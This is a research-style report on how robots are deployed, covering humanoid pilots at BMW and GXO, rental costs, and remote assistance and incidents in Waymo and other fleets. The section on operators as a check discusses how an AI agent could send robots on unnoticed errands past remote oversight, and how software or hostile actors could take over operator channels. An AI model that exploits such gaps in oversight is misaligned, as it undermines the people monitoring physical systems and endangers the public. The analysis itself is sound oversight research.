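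Specialist models that have practised the specific task currently do better at fine contact work, but several of the general models' poor results come from older versions. The puzzle-piece and bottle-cap tests both used GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out only on 17 November. On precision tasks in Playground's index, the leading model's odds did not measurably improve in the year to August 2026, then rose 21-fold in three months. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score at seating a part on the conveyor cart fits that trend, although the part was simulated and the model had practised.

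Two-arm work seems less likely to be a lasting barrier. Astra can already coordinate two hands without special software, and it probably failed with the nut and bolt more because it had trouble controlling force than because the task took two arms. Force is harder to judge from camera images than position, so tasks that depend on it may be among the last that general models learn.

General language models can also help build robot-specific models. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra to create simulated environments and training data, and Tsui and colleagues propose using FAEA's successful scripts as demonstrations for VLAs. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) lists studies in which Astra adapted to a task from demonstrations and feedback in its prompt, whereas a VLA would normally need fine-tuning.

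The two kinds of model differ partly in how much of their training uses robot data. A VLA usually starts as a vision-language model and then trains mostly on robot data. If Playground is right about how GPT-6.2 Astra became skilled, Astra also trained on some robot data, within a much larger mixture. The two kinds would still differ in size and speed, and a robot that has to keep its balance would need a small, fast network on board even if the same company made both.

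## Operating records from warehouses, factories and rented robots

By mid-2025, Amazon had more than a million robots in its warehouses, with software directing their traffic. Humanoids have a much shorter record. The best-documented customers have used between one and eight of them, each repeating one or two jobs. Two announcements cover another 2,000 humanoids, but both plans depend on conditions that the robots have not yet met.

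### Amazon's warehouses

Amazon announced its millionth robot in July 2025. The fleet worked at more than 300 sites, an average of roughly 3,000 robots per site, though Rivière and Denain note that most of the robots have limited autonomy. Amazon also introduced DeepFleet, an AI model trained on records of how its inventory moves. AWS, the company's cloud-computing arm, describes it as traffic management for thousands of drive units, the wheeled robots that carry goods across the warehouse floor. Amazon said at launch that DeepFleet would cut the robots' travel time by 10%. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) calls that figure an estimate, and its timing makes it closer to a forecast than a measurement.

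Nobody could approve every trip of 3,000 robots, and AI already directs this work without a person relaying each command. It does so only inside Amazon's buildings and only to move goods. An agent that buys something from Amazon probably sets a few of these robots moving, but it can't choose which ones or have them do anything except deliver the order.

Vulcan, the arm that calls staff when it cannot handle an item, does harder work. It picks products out of storage pods and stows others into compartments, using force sensors as well as cameras, and Amazon keeps retraining it on its own picks. Rivière and Denain judged that it works about as fast as a person but gets more done in a day because it needs no breaks. It works in a zone without people and can reach only a short distance.

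*Stow* (2025), a paper on a robot that does similar work, gives an unusually detailed record. The robot packs items into fabric pods at a large e-commerce warehouse, and people labelled the results of its latest 100,000 attempts. They recorded whether the robot succeeded, dropped the item, damaged something or was left holding the item, which then went back in the queue. Attempts to put an item into empty space had high success rates, and the failures usually came from calibration errors and uncertainty about the position and shape of the item in the gripper. The labellers also recorded items left sticking out of a bin, which can cause trouble later when the pods move.

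With 100,000 attempts, a tester can measure a 1% failure rate to within about 0.06 percentage points. Labeling each failure by type is just as useful, because a warehouse manager can then distinguish failures that lose a few seconds from those that break a product.

Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots like Vulcan might reach 99.9% reliability. A robot that handles 1,000 items in a shift would fail ten times at 99% reliability and once at 99.9%, so the last fraction of a percent largely determines how many staff the robots need. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads heavy boxes at Gap warehouses, appears to work faster than a person, but it still needs an employee to bring it to each container.

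### Figure at BMW

In 2025, Figure's humanoids loaded sheet-metal parts for welding at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 90,000 parts and 1,250 hours of running time over 11 months, with ten-hour weekday shifts once the robot was in full use. That is about 72 parts an hour. The 1,250 hours would fill 125 ten-hour shifts, about half of the weekdays in the period.

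BMW Group confirmed in June 2026 that the robot had supported the production of more than 30,000 cars, which makes this record stronger than a maker's claim alone. BMW described the work as a ten-month pilot. The robot handled three parts per car, a small share of the work in a body shop.

Figure's early public claims went well beyond what its robots were doing. In February 2025, Adcock said that a "fleet" was already performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that until March, a Figure robot had only practised outside production hours. By April, a single robot was doing the same limited job during production.

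The hardware also failed. heise's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s* describes faults in a forearm circuit board that connected the main computer to the wrist. Figure's redesign let the main computer control the wrist directly. Figure then retired the model. Its successor, Figure 03, arrived in Spartanburg in 2026 to put parts in the order the assembly line needs them. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) describes this as a first demonstration of the job.

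### Digit and Apollo at GXO

Digit, a humanoid with bird-like legs and claw-like grippers, has the longest commercial record. Its maker, Agility Robotics, tested it in late 2023 with GXO, which runs warehouses for other businesses. GXO signed a multi-year rental contract in June 2024. At GXO's site in Flowery Branch, Georgia, Digit takes plastic bins called totes from mobile robots and places them on conveyors. According to Agility's *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment*, it also stacks them on the floor.

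Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investment site's review of the public record, notes that neither Agility nor GXO has said how many hours the 100,000 totes took. Agility's October 2026 slides list three robots at GXO. If the robots moved 100,000 totes evenly over the 28 months since the contract began, together they handled about 170 per weekday, which one robot moving a tote every minute would finish in under three hours. The true figure is probably higher, since both companies say "more than" 100,000 and have not published a newer total.

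Agility reports that Digit is about 98% accurate at GXO "while on-task", which presumably excludes time spent charging, stopped or waiting for help. It also reports more than 65,000 hours of operation across all customers. GeekWire reported that number in June 2026, and Agility was still using it in November.

Agility's reported number of customer sites may include some that don't have robots yet. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, writes that Agility said it had deployed Digit at nine customer sites. Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI* refers to "deployment commitments" at nine facilities, and a customer can commit before any robot arrives.

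Agility's revenue suggests that few of its robots were bringing in money. The company took in $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and sold no robots. At the $8,500 a month it plans to charge for its next model, Digit 5, this would pay for three to four robots working for the whole half-year. The number at work was probably somewhat higher, because older models may cost less to rent and pilots may be discounted.

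| Robot and customer | At work | Planned, ordered or conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Figure at BMW | One Figure 02 in April 2025, since retired; Figure 03 demonstrated in 2026 | Putting parts in order with Figure 03 |
| Digit at GXO | Three robots in Georgia | Two more sites from early 2027 |
| Digit at the parts maker Schaeffler | Three by Schaeffler's count, eight by Agility's | A stated aim of 100 plants by 2030 |
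| Digit at Toyota's Canadian subsidiary | Three being deployed in April 2026 | Seven under contract |
| Digit 5 for an undisclosed customer | None; Agility has built about ten | 1,000 robots on a three-year contract |
| Apptronik's Apollo at GXO | Trials | Up to 1,000 robots over four years |
| AgiBot at the electronics maker Longcheer | Eight robots over six days in June 2026 | More factory work in 2026 and 2027 |

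News reports sometimes mix up current and planned deployments. GXO's Digit robots are working only in Georgia, but 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026) reports that GXO has introduced them in Georgia, North Carolina and Tennessee since 2023. EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026) gives early 2027 as the start date for North Carolina and Tennessee.

The order for 1,000 Digits accounts for all of the "more than $300 million" in orders that Agility advertises. The buyer is a related party, which means it already has ties to Agility, and the order depends on the robots reaching agreed milestones and having certain features. The buyer also receives rights to Agility shares as the robots go into service. An order on these terms is weaker evidence of demand than a customer renting thirty robots after trying three.

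In November 2026, GXO and Apptronik signed an agreement on the humanoid robot Apollo. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that trials in working warehouses will start in 2027 and cover picking, packing and moving cases. The companies will judge each use against agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations. If the robots meet them, the first deployment will follow in North America in late 2027. 商傳媒 reports that Apollo reached 96% of the human baseline in test tasks such as kitting (gathering the items for a job into one set). GXO also needs to know how the robot performs through a busy season, which a test of speed doesn't show.

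GXO is also renting robots from a third company, Reflex Robotics. GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has told investors that humanoids have not yet produced a clear return, and he expects one in a couple of years. He has little reason to understate the results, so his assessment is more persuasive than the makers' totals.

Every Digit in service works in a cage or a separate zone because it cannot yet detect humans, according to New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026), a weaker source. *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Agility's co-founder told investors that coming versions will be able to work alongside people. A cage protects staff without anyone having to watch the robot, but the person or agent commanding it can move only what is inside.

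### Factories in China

AgiBot, a Shanghai company, had produced 15,000 humanoids by June 2026, but its best-documented factory job used eight. From 23 to 28 June, they loaded and unloaded parts around the clock on a Longcheer tablet line in Nanchang. China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports that they worked to within a millimetre and told good products from faulty ones with a 100% success rate. The eight robots worked at most 1,152 hours in total, nearly as many as Figure logged at BMW in 11 months.

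China Daily calls the run "prototype validation", and the figures come from AgiBot. The company took about four months to get its first workstation running and one to two weeks for each copy. If that holds elsewhere, teaching robots a job is slow, but adding more robots to the same job is quick. An AgiBot executive said the main obstacle to wider use was finding jobs that pay, since the company can already build enough robots.

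UBTech's Walker S2 reaches 30% to 50% of human productivity on selected tasks, according to a Financial Times figure cited in *Bodies, Brains and the Real World* (Shimel, 2026). At those rates, it would need 16 to 27 hours to do what a person does in eight, so at 30% it would fall short of one person's working day even if it ran around the clock.

The battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs. It claims the robots match human speed with 99% reliability, which Rivière and Denain consider notable because the connectors are on cables that twist and sag. At 99%, one connector in a hundred needs a second try or a person. CATL runs the factory, so it would notice bad connections, but it has an interest in looking advanced, and nobody outside the company has checked the number.

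A smaller trial gave stronger evidence of reliability. Nexithon Technologies reports that PIABOT's G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error and cut the time per seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9. With no failures in that many independent attempts, the true error rate is very likely below about 0.13%. The result doesn't show how the robot would perform on a second shift, with a new supplier's parts or with a worn gripper.

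### Folding napkins and towels

Soft objects are hard for robots to handle because they change shape whenever a gripper touches them. DYNA has the best record of handling them for long periods. Its DYNA-1 model folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, or about 35 an hour, with no human interventions. It worked at about 60% of human speed and had a 99.4% success rate, which implies about five bad folds.

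DYNA worked on a larger scale for paying customers. At Monster Laundry, it folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. That is about 2,200 towels a day, of which about 22 failed. One robot working nonstop at the napkin pace could have folded only about 77,000 items in that time, so DYNA must have used several robots or folded towels much faster.

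Rivière and Denain, who collected both records, found no stronger evidence of a laundry robot working for a long time in real conditions. The towel figure is better evidence that the work is worth paying for, because customers judged the result, but only the napkin run includes a count of interventions. Uniform towels are also an easy case, and somebody can refold a badly folded one. DYNA has shown a newer model folding about 40 shirts an hour in varied fabrics and sizes. Rivière and Denain treat this as a demonstration because the company's commercial work was still towels and napkins.

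### What a rental contract covers

Agility's stock-market filing is the most detailed public account of a robot-as-a-service contract for humanoids. Crowe reports a price of about $8,500 a month for Digit 5, which covers the robot, its software and its maintenance, plus a one-time deployment fee of $25,000. Over the five years that the company assumes a robot will last, the customer would pay $535,000. Buying the robot would cost $400,000 over the same period: about $200,000 for the robot, $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance.

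The renter pays more in total but takes less risk, because Agility bears the loss if the robot breaks or a better model appears. For example, Figure retired the model it used at BMW after one pilot. In *Agility Robotics*, an investor's analysis of the filing, Sankar (2026) found an unexplained $2.8 million write-down in 2025, which he reads as a sign that early Digits went out of use before their five years were up.

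The fee is fixed, so a customer pays the same for one shift as for three. Agility has published no uptime figure for Digit, and the value of any uptime promise would depend on which hours the contract defines as uptime. A robot might count as available while it waits for somebody to pick up a tote it dropped. A customer would want a guaranteed number of totes per week, with a refund for any shortfall.

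Agility accounts for these contracts as services, not leases. Under the accounting rules, a contract is a lease if it gives the customer the right to control the use of a particular asset, and Agility concluded that its contracts do not. The customer pays for totes to be moved, and Agility could presumably swap one robot for another as long as the totes keep moving.

### Cost per productive hour

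The monthly price becomes comparable with a wage only after some arithmetic:

cost per productive hour = (monthly fee + deployment fee ÷ months of contract) ÷ (hours switched on × share of those hours spent working × speed compared with a person)

Over a three-year contract, Digit 5's $25,000 deployment fee adds about $694 a month, bringing the monthly total to $9,194. One eight-hour shift each weekday is about 173 hours a month. If the robot worked the whole time at a person's speed, each hour would cost $53. Sankar gets $49 because he leaves out the deployment fee.

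| Schedule | Hours per month | Always working, at human speed | Working 90% of the time, at half human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weekday shift | 173 | $53 | $118 |
| Two weekday shifts | 347 | $27 | $59 |
| 20 hours every day | 608 | $15 | $34 |

The 90% and the half speed are assumptions, because nobody has published either number for Digit. Sankar estimates that an American warehouse worker costs $24 to $28 an hour, including taxes and benefits or an agency's markup. By his calculation, Digit matches that cost at about two shifts. If the robot is half as fast as a person, it would still be more expensive even running 20 hours a day.

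Human help adds to the cost of running a robot. If a worker paid $26 an hour spends six minutes of every hour freeing or restarting the robot, that adds $2.60 to each hour the robot is switched on. If the robot is half as fast as a person, the help adds $5.20 to the cost of the work a person does in an hour. The worker may also lose time walking to the robot and returning to their own task.

Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, earlier gave customers a target of earning back the robot's cost in under two years, measured against a worker who costs $30 an hour, according to The Robot Report. Meeting that target at Digit 5's purchase price would take about 94 hours of work a week at full human speed. A warehouse that runs day and night could do this, but a customer with one shift would be better off hiring a worker.

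### Who commands a rented robot

Renting makes robots affordable to more customers. A customer can start with $33,500 for the first month instead of $220,000 upfront, and 1X offered its home humanoid in early 2026 for $500 a month. Supply still depends on the provider's money, because the provider has to pay to build each robot before earning anything from it. Sankar estimates that the parts for one Digit cost about $150,000, so 1,000 rented robots would tie up about $150 million.

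The provider keeps most of the control over the robots. Agility runs its fleets through Arc, its own cloud platform. At Flowery Branch, Arc coordinates the handover from the mobile robots to Digit and then to the conveyors (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand*, 2026). Users also map buildings and define workflows in Arc, but Agility can still change or suspend the software, and a customer who stops paying presumably loses the robot.

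An agent that manages GXO's warehouse software could therefore request more totes and have Digit move them without a person relaying the request. It could not order Digit to do a task that has no workflow set up. Someone would also have to sign the contract, map the site and install the robot before the agent's first request, so an agent with only a budget could not get a working humanoid by the next morning. Renting is more useful to an agent for buying a particular physical service than for controlling a robot freely, unless the provider also opens its software to outside commands.

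Providers could change this by selling robot time in smaller units. Like a cloud computing service, a fleet already installed in a shared warehouse could serve many short-term customers. None of the contracts described here works this way, but a fixed fee gives customers that run only one shift a reason to let others use the robots during idle hours, if their provider allows it.

### Interventions and failed pilots

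Nexithon Technologies lists four numbers that determine whether a deployment of Digit pays off: how fast each robot moves totes, how many hours it works, how much of the time it is available, and how often a person has to help. Nobody publishes any of them. How often a person has to help matters most for an agent that would act without human help. At one tote a minute, 98% accuracy would mean more than one mistake an hour. A night shift without staff is realistic if Digit corrects most of these by itself, but if a person has to fix each one, someone has to stay nearby all night.

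Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts at company offices and campuses for more than six months, and that people had to teleoperate them in many unusual situations.

Failed pilots are harder to find because the companies involved have little reason to announce them. Amazon, which has invested in Agility, has run several pilots of Digit since 2023. Agility told GeekWire in June 2026 that it had completed them and looked forward to working with Amazon again when the next model was ready. Amazon has more warehouse robots than anyone else but had apparently not put Digit into regular service, so the pilots probably did not convince it to adopt the current model. Neither company has published results that show whether speed, price or safety was the reason.

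Unreported failures make the field look more successful than it is. If ten warehouses tried a humanoid and eight sent it back, the public would see two announcements of expansion and perhaps a few old press releases about pilots. GXO is unusual in reporting both an expansion and the lack of a financial return. Its reports on its two new Digit sites will be more informative if they include how often staff have to step in.

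## Operating records of teleoperated and remotely assisted fleets

In February 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 70 remote assistants on duty for roughly 3,000 cars. They could advise the cars' software but could not steer. In October, 1X's home humanoid NEO was on sale for $20,000, but an operator in a virtual-reality (VR) headset still controlled it, so an AI agent that gave NEO a chore would have been relying on a person as well as a robot.

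### Moving, advising and watching

Remote staff may control a robot's movements (teleoperation), advise a robot that drives itself (remote assistance), or only monitor it through camera images or status reports. Staff who only monitor raise an alarm or send help when something looks wrong. A fleet can switch between these arrangements within minutes. At Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, staff monitor the cars and advise one when its software sends a request.

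Videos seldom reveal whether a neural network or a person in a headset is controlling a robot, because the movements look the same and the operator is usually off camera. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), a check by a small independent site, looked at ten videos from robot makers on 28 October. Three, all from Figure, stated that the robot was acting autonomously, and one from AgiBot was partly labelled. Five gave no indication, and the site could not check one from 1X. It found no video that told viewers when a person was steering, though the sample is small and the labels are the makers' own claims.

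Totals of deliveries or miles don't show how much of the driving people did. A robot that completed 1,000 deliveries might have driven itself each time, or a person might have driven it the whole way. Even a "driverless" car may get human help, because the car industry's definitions allow a remote person to advise an automated car without counting as its driver. To tell these arrangements apart, a customer would need to know the minutes of human work per hour of robot work.

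### Robots in homes, demonstrations and shops

*Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) reported in July that 1X's NEO robot would reach American homes in late 2026. Customers could pay $20,000 outright or $499 a month, after a $200 deposit. Operators would control the robot at first because it could not yet work fully on its own. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (Компьютерра, 2026) described the same arrangement three months later.

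NEO's hands have touch sensing, force control and some water resistance. In *Home robots can already walk*, Vargas (2026) considered reliable autonomy the missing part. A skilled operator can use good hands immediately, so 1X can sell a useful service before its software is ready and can also collect training data from the sessions. But if an operator cost $15 an hour, the $499 monthly subscription would pay for only about 33 hours, or a little over an hour a day, with nothing left for the robot itself.

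The operator can also see into the customer's home. When 1X opened orders in October 2025, it said that owners would schedule and approve the operator's sessions and could put parts of the home off limits. An agent with access to the owner's account might be able to book a session, but a person would still carry out the chore and could refuse a strange request.

Tesla's Optimus shows how hard it is to judge a humanoid's autonomy from its public appearances. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests while people remotely controlled much of what the robots did. In a video from a Miami event in December 2025, an Optimus raised its hands to its head, as if taking off a headset, and fell backwards. Many viewers concluded that it was copying an operator, which is plausible but unproven. Rivière and Denain report that in early 2026 Elon Musk described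 Grok, his company xAI's language model, as the future orchestration layer for Optimus. Grok would then do the planning, but Musk's statement doesn't show that Optimus can carry out the plans without an operator.

Remote operators have a narrower job at the Tokyo company Telexistence, which makes robots that restock drinks in Japanese convenience stores. The robots do most of the work themselves. When one drops a can, a worker in Manila puts on a VR headset and recovers it with hand controls. In 2025 each worker monitored about 50 robots, teleoperating them only occasionally. This arrangement works partly because leaving a dropped can for a few minutes does little harm.

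### What Waymo's assistants may do

The most detailed disclosures about remote staff come from self-driving vehicle companies. On 3 February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies to ask how their remote assistants worked. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, answered that its staff can offer only information or advice and cannot steer, brake or accelerate. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla told the senator that its staff may drive a robotaxi remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour.

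| Company | What remote staff may do | Where they work | One-way signal delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Advise, or approve a choice the vehicle proposes | Michigan | 100 to 140 milliseconds; 500 at worst |
| Tesla | Advise, change the route, nudge the car, and drive it slowly as a last resort | Texas and California | Not disclosed |
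| Waymo | Advise; specially trained staff can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Median 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Advise | United States | 333 milliseconds at worst |

By 17 February, Waymo had never used its 2 mph tool outside training. In normal service, a Waymo car that meets an ambiguous situation sends a request, which software passes to an available assistant with the right certification. The assistant might check whether the car is empty or suggest a path around an obstacle. Answers take seconds on average, and the car keeps driving while it waits. It can reject the assistant's suggestion. According to Waymo, the car resolves the great majority of requests itself before an assistant answers.

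About half of Waymo's assistants are in the Philippines. The more experienced Event Response Team, which handles collisions, police and towing, works only in the United States. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that nobody continuously watches a particular car or group of cars. A Waymo assistant therefore knows much less about what a car is doing than a Zoox employee who monitors the fleet, and far less than someone steering NEO.

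None of the seven companies would disclose how often its staff help. Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey in February that the raw number of requests mattered little because its cars resolved most of them alone, and that requests per mile had fallen. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office, argued in March that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. The senator had also asked how often human input changes a car's driving plan, which would do much to settle the disagreement, but Waymo withheld that figure as a trade secret.

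### A wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading children. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

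Markey's office took the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. That doubt seems justified here, since the car had stopped on its own and moved only after a person gave it a wrong answer. The office also asked whether the assistant held a US driver's licence or saw delayed images. Waymo's overseas staffing is an unlikely cause, given the assistant's location. A delay of a fraction of a second is not a convincing explanation either, because the car was waiting for the answer.

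Waymo had already told regulators in December 2025 that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software after earlier school-bus incidents. The January case shows that adding a person to a decision can make it worse, because software that stayed stopped without asking anyone would have obeyed the law.

### What the crash figures cover

Waymo compares its crash record with an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in the car. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 estimated for human drivers. They were in about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the estimate of about 58 for human drivers.

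The benchmark involves some judgment. Waymo raised the human rate for injury crashes because an estimated 32% are not reported to the police. It also adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Errors in these adjustments could change the 82% figure somewhat, but unreported crashes would explain only a small part of the gap.

Waymo also did better than human drivers in an independent study, but by a smaller margin. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports on an analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four markets, but a higher rate in Austin. The Austin result may reflect a small number of miles, since Waymo opened its public service there only in 2025.

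These figures measure the cars together with their remote assistants. They are good evidence that the whole service is safer than human driving on the streets it covers, but they can't show how the cars would perform without the assistants. As analysts cited by Quartz (2026) have pointed out, the cars also work only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. A household robot has no such map when it enters a new kitchen.

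### The freeway suspension

Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, where several of its cars drove into active construction zones in May 2026. In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because the software could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed (NHTSA, 2026). By 29 June, Waymo had updated every car capable of driverless operation. It also gave its remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered such a zone, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

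The problem came back in November, when three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026). Another appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways until it shows that it has fixed the problem.

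Waymo then stopped freeway rides in the rest of the country too. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Rides on city streets continued.

Assistants who wait for questions are poorly placed to prevent this kind of failure because they can help only if the car's software detects something unusual. A car that drives into a closure at speed has probably not detected the closure. People watching every freeway trip might have caught the mistake, but Waymo would have needed many more staff. Regulators provided an outside check after the cars had entered the site.

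The suspension also shows how quickly a fleet can lose permission to operate. Waymo's software drives every car, so a fault in it affects thousands of vehicles. Customers or agents that relied on freeway trips lost them in all five areas within days.

### Sidewalk delivery robots

Small delivery robots do an easier job than robotaxis. They move at about walking pace on pavements, and when their software can't handle a situation, they can usually stop without much danger to anyone. Companies can therefore deploy them with less reliable software and have remote operators handle the difficult parts. Coco, a Los Angeles company, started with remote pilots driving its robots. Starship's robots drive themselves for most of a trip, and staff can step in when one gets stuck.

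Rivière and Denain rated food delivery as a pilot deployment but found robots doing it commercially in several cities in February 2026. The number of meals delivered would not distinguish a company like Coco in its early days from one whose robots rarely needed help, although their costs would be very different.

If a delivery robot needs a person for one minute at each of ten street crossings an hour, it takes ten minutes of an operator's time, so one operator can serve at most six robots. If the robots learned to handle nine of the ten crossings alone, the same operator could serve sixty. Customers might not notice the change, because their meals would arrive as before.

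### How many robots one operator can serve

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Suppose each robot needs help r times in every hour it works, and each intervention takes an operator t hours. Each working robot then uses r × t hours of the operator's time per hour. An operator has only one hour to give, so:

maximum number of working robots per operator = 1 / (r × t)

If a robot needs four three-minute interventions an hour, r = 4 and t = 0.05, so one operator can keep at most five such robots working. If a robot needs constant steering, r × t = 1 and the operator can serve only one. Halving either the number or the length of interventions doubles the limit.

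An operator would reach the limit only if each call for help came exactly when the previous intervention ended. Real calls come at irregular times, so two robots may get stuck at once and then none for ten minutes. The table uses a standard queueing model in which calls arrive at random, interventions vary around an average of three minutes, and a stuck robot waits until the operator is free.

| Robots assigned to one operator | Robots working, on average | Average wait before help begins |
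|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | None |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.1 minutes |
| 5 | 3.6 | 3.0 minutes |
| 10 | 4.9 | 12.6 minutes |

With five robots, one or two are out of action at any moment. Adding five more raises output by only about a third and leaves each stuck robot waiting over 12 minutes. A company can reduce the wait by pooling its operators, as Waymo does, so that a call can go to whoever is free.

Pooling operators doesn't help much when many robots need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed and stopped cars added to the congestion. *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026) mentions that jam and another on 4 July, when fireworks and heavy traffic disrupted the cars and many ran out of battery. A fleet needs either enough operators to handle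 peak demand or robots that can wait safely for help.

The formula also gives an upper limit on how much help Waymo's cars receive, a rate the company keeps secret. Waymo's 3,000 cars and 70 assistants work out to about 43 cars per assistant, but some cars are always parked or charging. The fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, or roughly 24,000 miles in an average hour. At an assumed average speed of 15 mph, about 1,600 cars are moving at once, or 23 per assistant. If every assistant were busy all the time, each moving car would get about 2.6 minutes of human attention an hour. The true figure must be lower, since assistants take breaks and do other work.

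Waymo's staffing numbers show that its cars need little human time, but the cars could still make short requests often. An assistant who answered one every 30 seconds would handle 120 an hour. The fleet drives about 340 miles per assistant in that time, which would allow a request about every three miles.

Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors has since shut down, needed far more people per car than Waymo. Guillaud, citing The New York Times, writes that Cruise had 1.5 workers for each car and that they stepped in every few kilometres. Keeping one seat filled around the clock takes about four full-time workers, so Waymo's 70 seats imply about 300 people, or one for every ten cars. The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest because Cruise's number may include other operations staff, but it is still large and shows how far remote staffing per car can fall as a service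 matures.

### Operators as a check, and their controls as an interface

A remote operator can notice a robot doing something it shouldn't, but how much the operator sees depends on the arrangement. Someone steering NEO sees the whole chore and would have to take part in any harm the robot did. An assistant with five robots, each needing 12 minutes of help an hour, sees at most a fifth of each robot's work. A Waymo assistant sees only the moments that the car's software flags.

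A more reliable robot therefore gets less oversight from remote assistants. If an agent sent a delivery robot on an unusual errand and the robot never got stuck, no assistant would have a reason to check on it. Logs help people discover such errands later. Waymo records and audits every exchange between an assistant and a car, and Aurora links each session to the employee's identity. But an audit of those exchanges would not cover a trip on which the robot never requested help.

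Software could also use the operator's controls. The Austin car's question needed only a yes or no, which a language model that can read images could give. Current language models take seconds to reply, but so do Waymo's assistants, so the delay would not rule the models out. Teleoperation is harder to take over because the operator has to correct the movement continuously. But language models have already done some of this work with slow machines such as robot arms, using camera images to choose each movement.

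In Anthropic's simulated arm tests, newer models were better at judging a robot policy's proposals, which is the skill a remote assistant needs. However, a model that supervises an arm well might still misinterpret a road scene, such as one with a school bus.

A company also has a financial reason to make the change. An operator who costs $26 an hour and serves five robots adds $5.20 to the cost of each robot-hour, or $104,000 a day for a fleet of 1,000 robots working 20 hours a day. If a model could handle half of the calls at a small fraction of the price, the company would save nearly $52,000 a day. The company would probably give the model the easiest calls first and keep people for the rest, unless the law required a human to answer them all.

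An outsider would find the channel harder to use. *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026), from the news service MLex, quotes Markey's warning that hostile actors who took over an overseas centre could gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". The companies' descriptions suggest more limited control, since most of the cars accept only advice and can reject it. But the wrong answer in Austin was enough to send a car past a stopped school bus. Waymo and Tesla require operators to log in with a hardware security device, and Waymo limits each account to the functions its holder has passed a test for.

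The more likely way for software to replace the remote operator is for the fleet's owner to make the change. The robot would receive the same kinds of messages over the same connection, and the customer would see no difference in its work. Robots that had depended on a person in the hardest situations would then have no human intermediary, even if their own software had not improved.

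## Counts of robots in service and estimates of future production

About five million industrial robots work in the world's factories, but by September 2026 makers had shipped only around 60,000 humanoids in total. Even software that could do any manual job would be limited by the number of robots already built. Humanoid output has been doubling roughly every six months, though most buyers so far have wanted the robots for shows, research or training data.

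### What each figure counts

Production is the number of robots built, shipments are the number sent to customers, installations are the number that start work at a site, and the operational stock is the number still working. The operational stock matters most to an agent that needs a robot now, but few types of robot have a reliable figure for it.

Epoch AI's production estimates cover the widest range of machines. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates 2025 output for five types of robot.

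| Type | Production in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months | Research and marketing |
| Quadrupeds | About 81,000 | 10 months | Inspection, security and surveillance |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | 98 months | Electronics and car manufacturing |
| Wheeled robots | About 33 million | 42 months | Mostly vacuuming floors |
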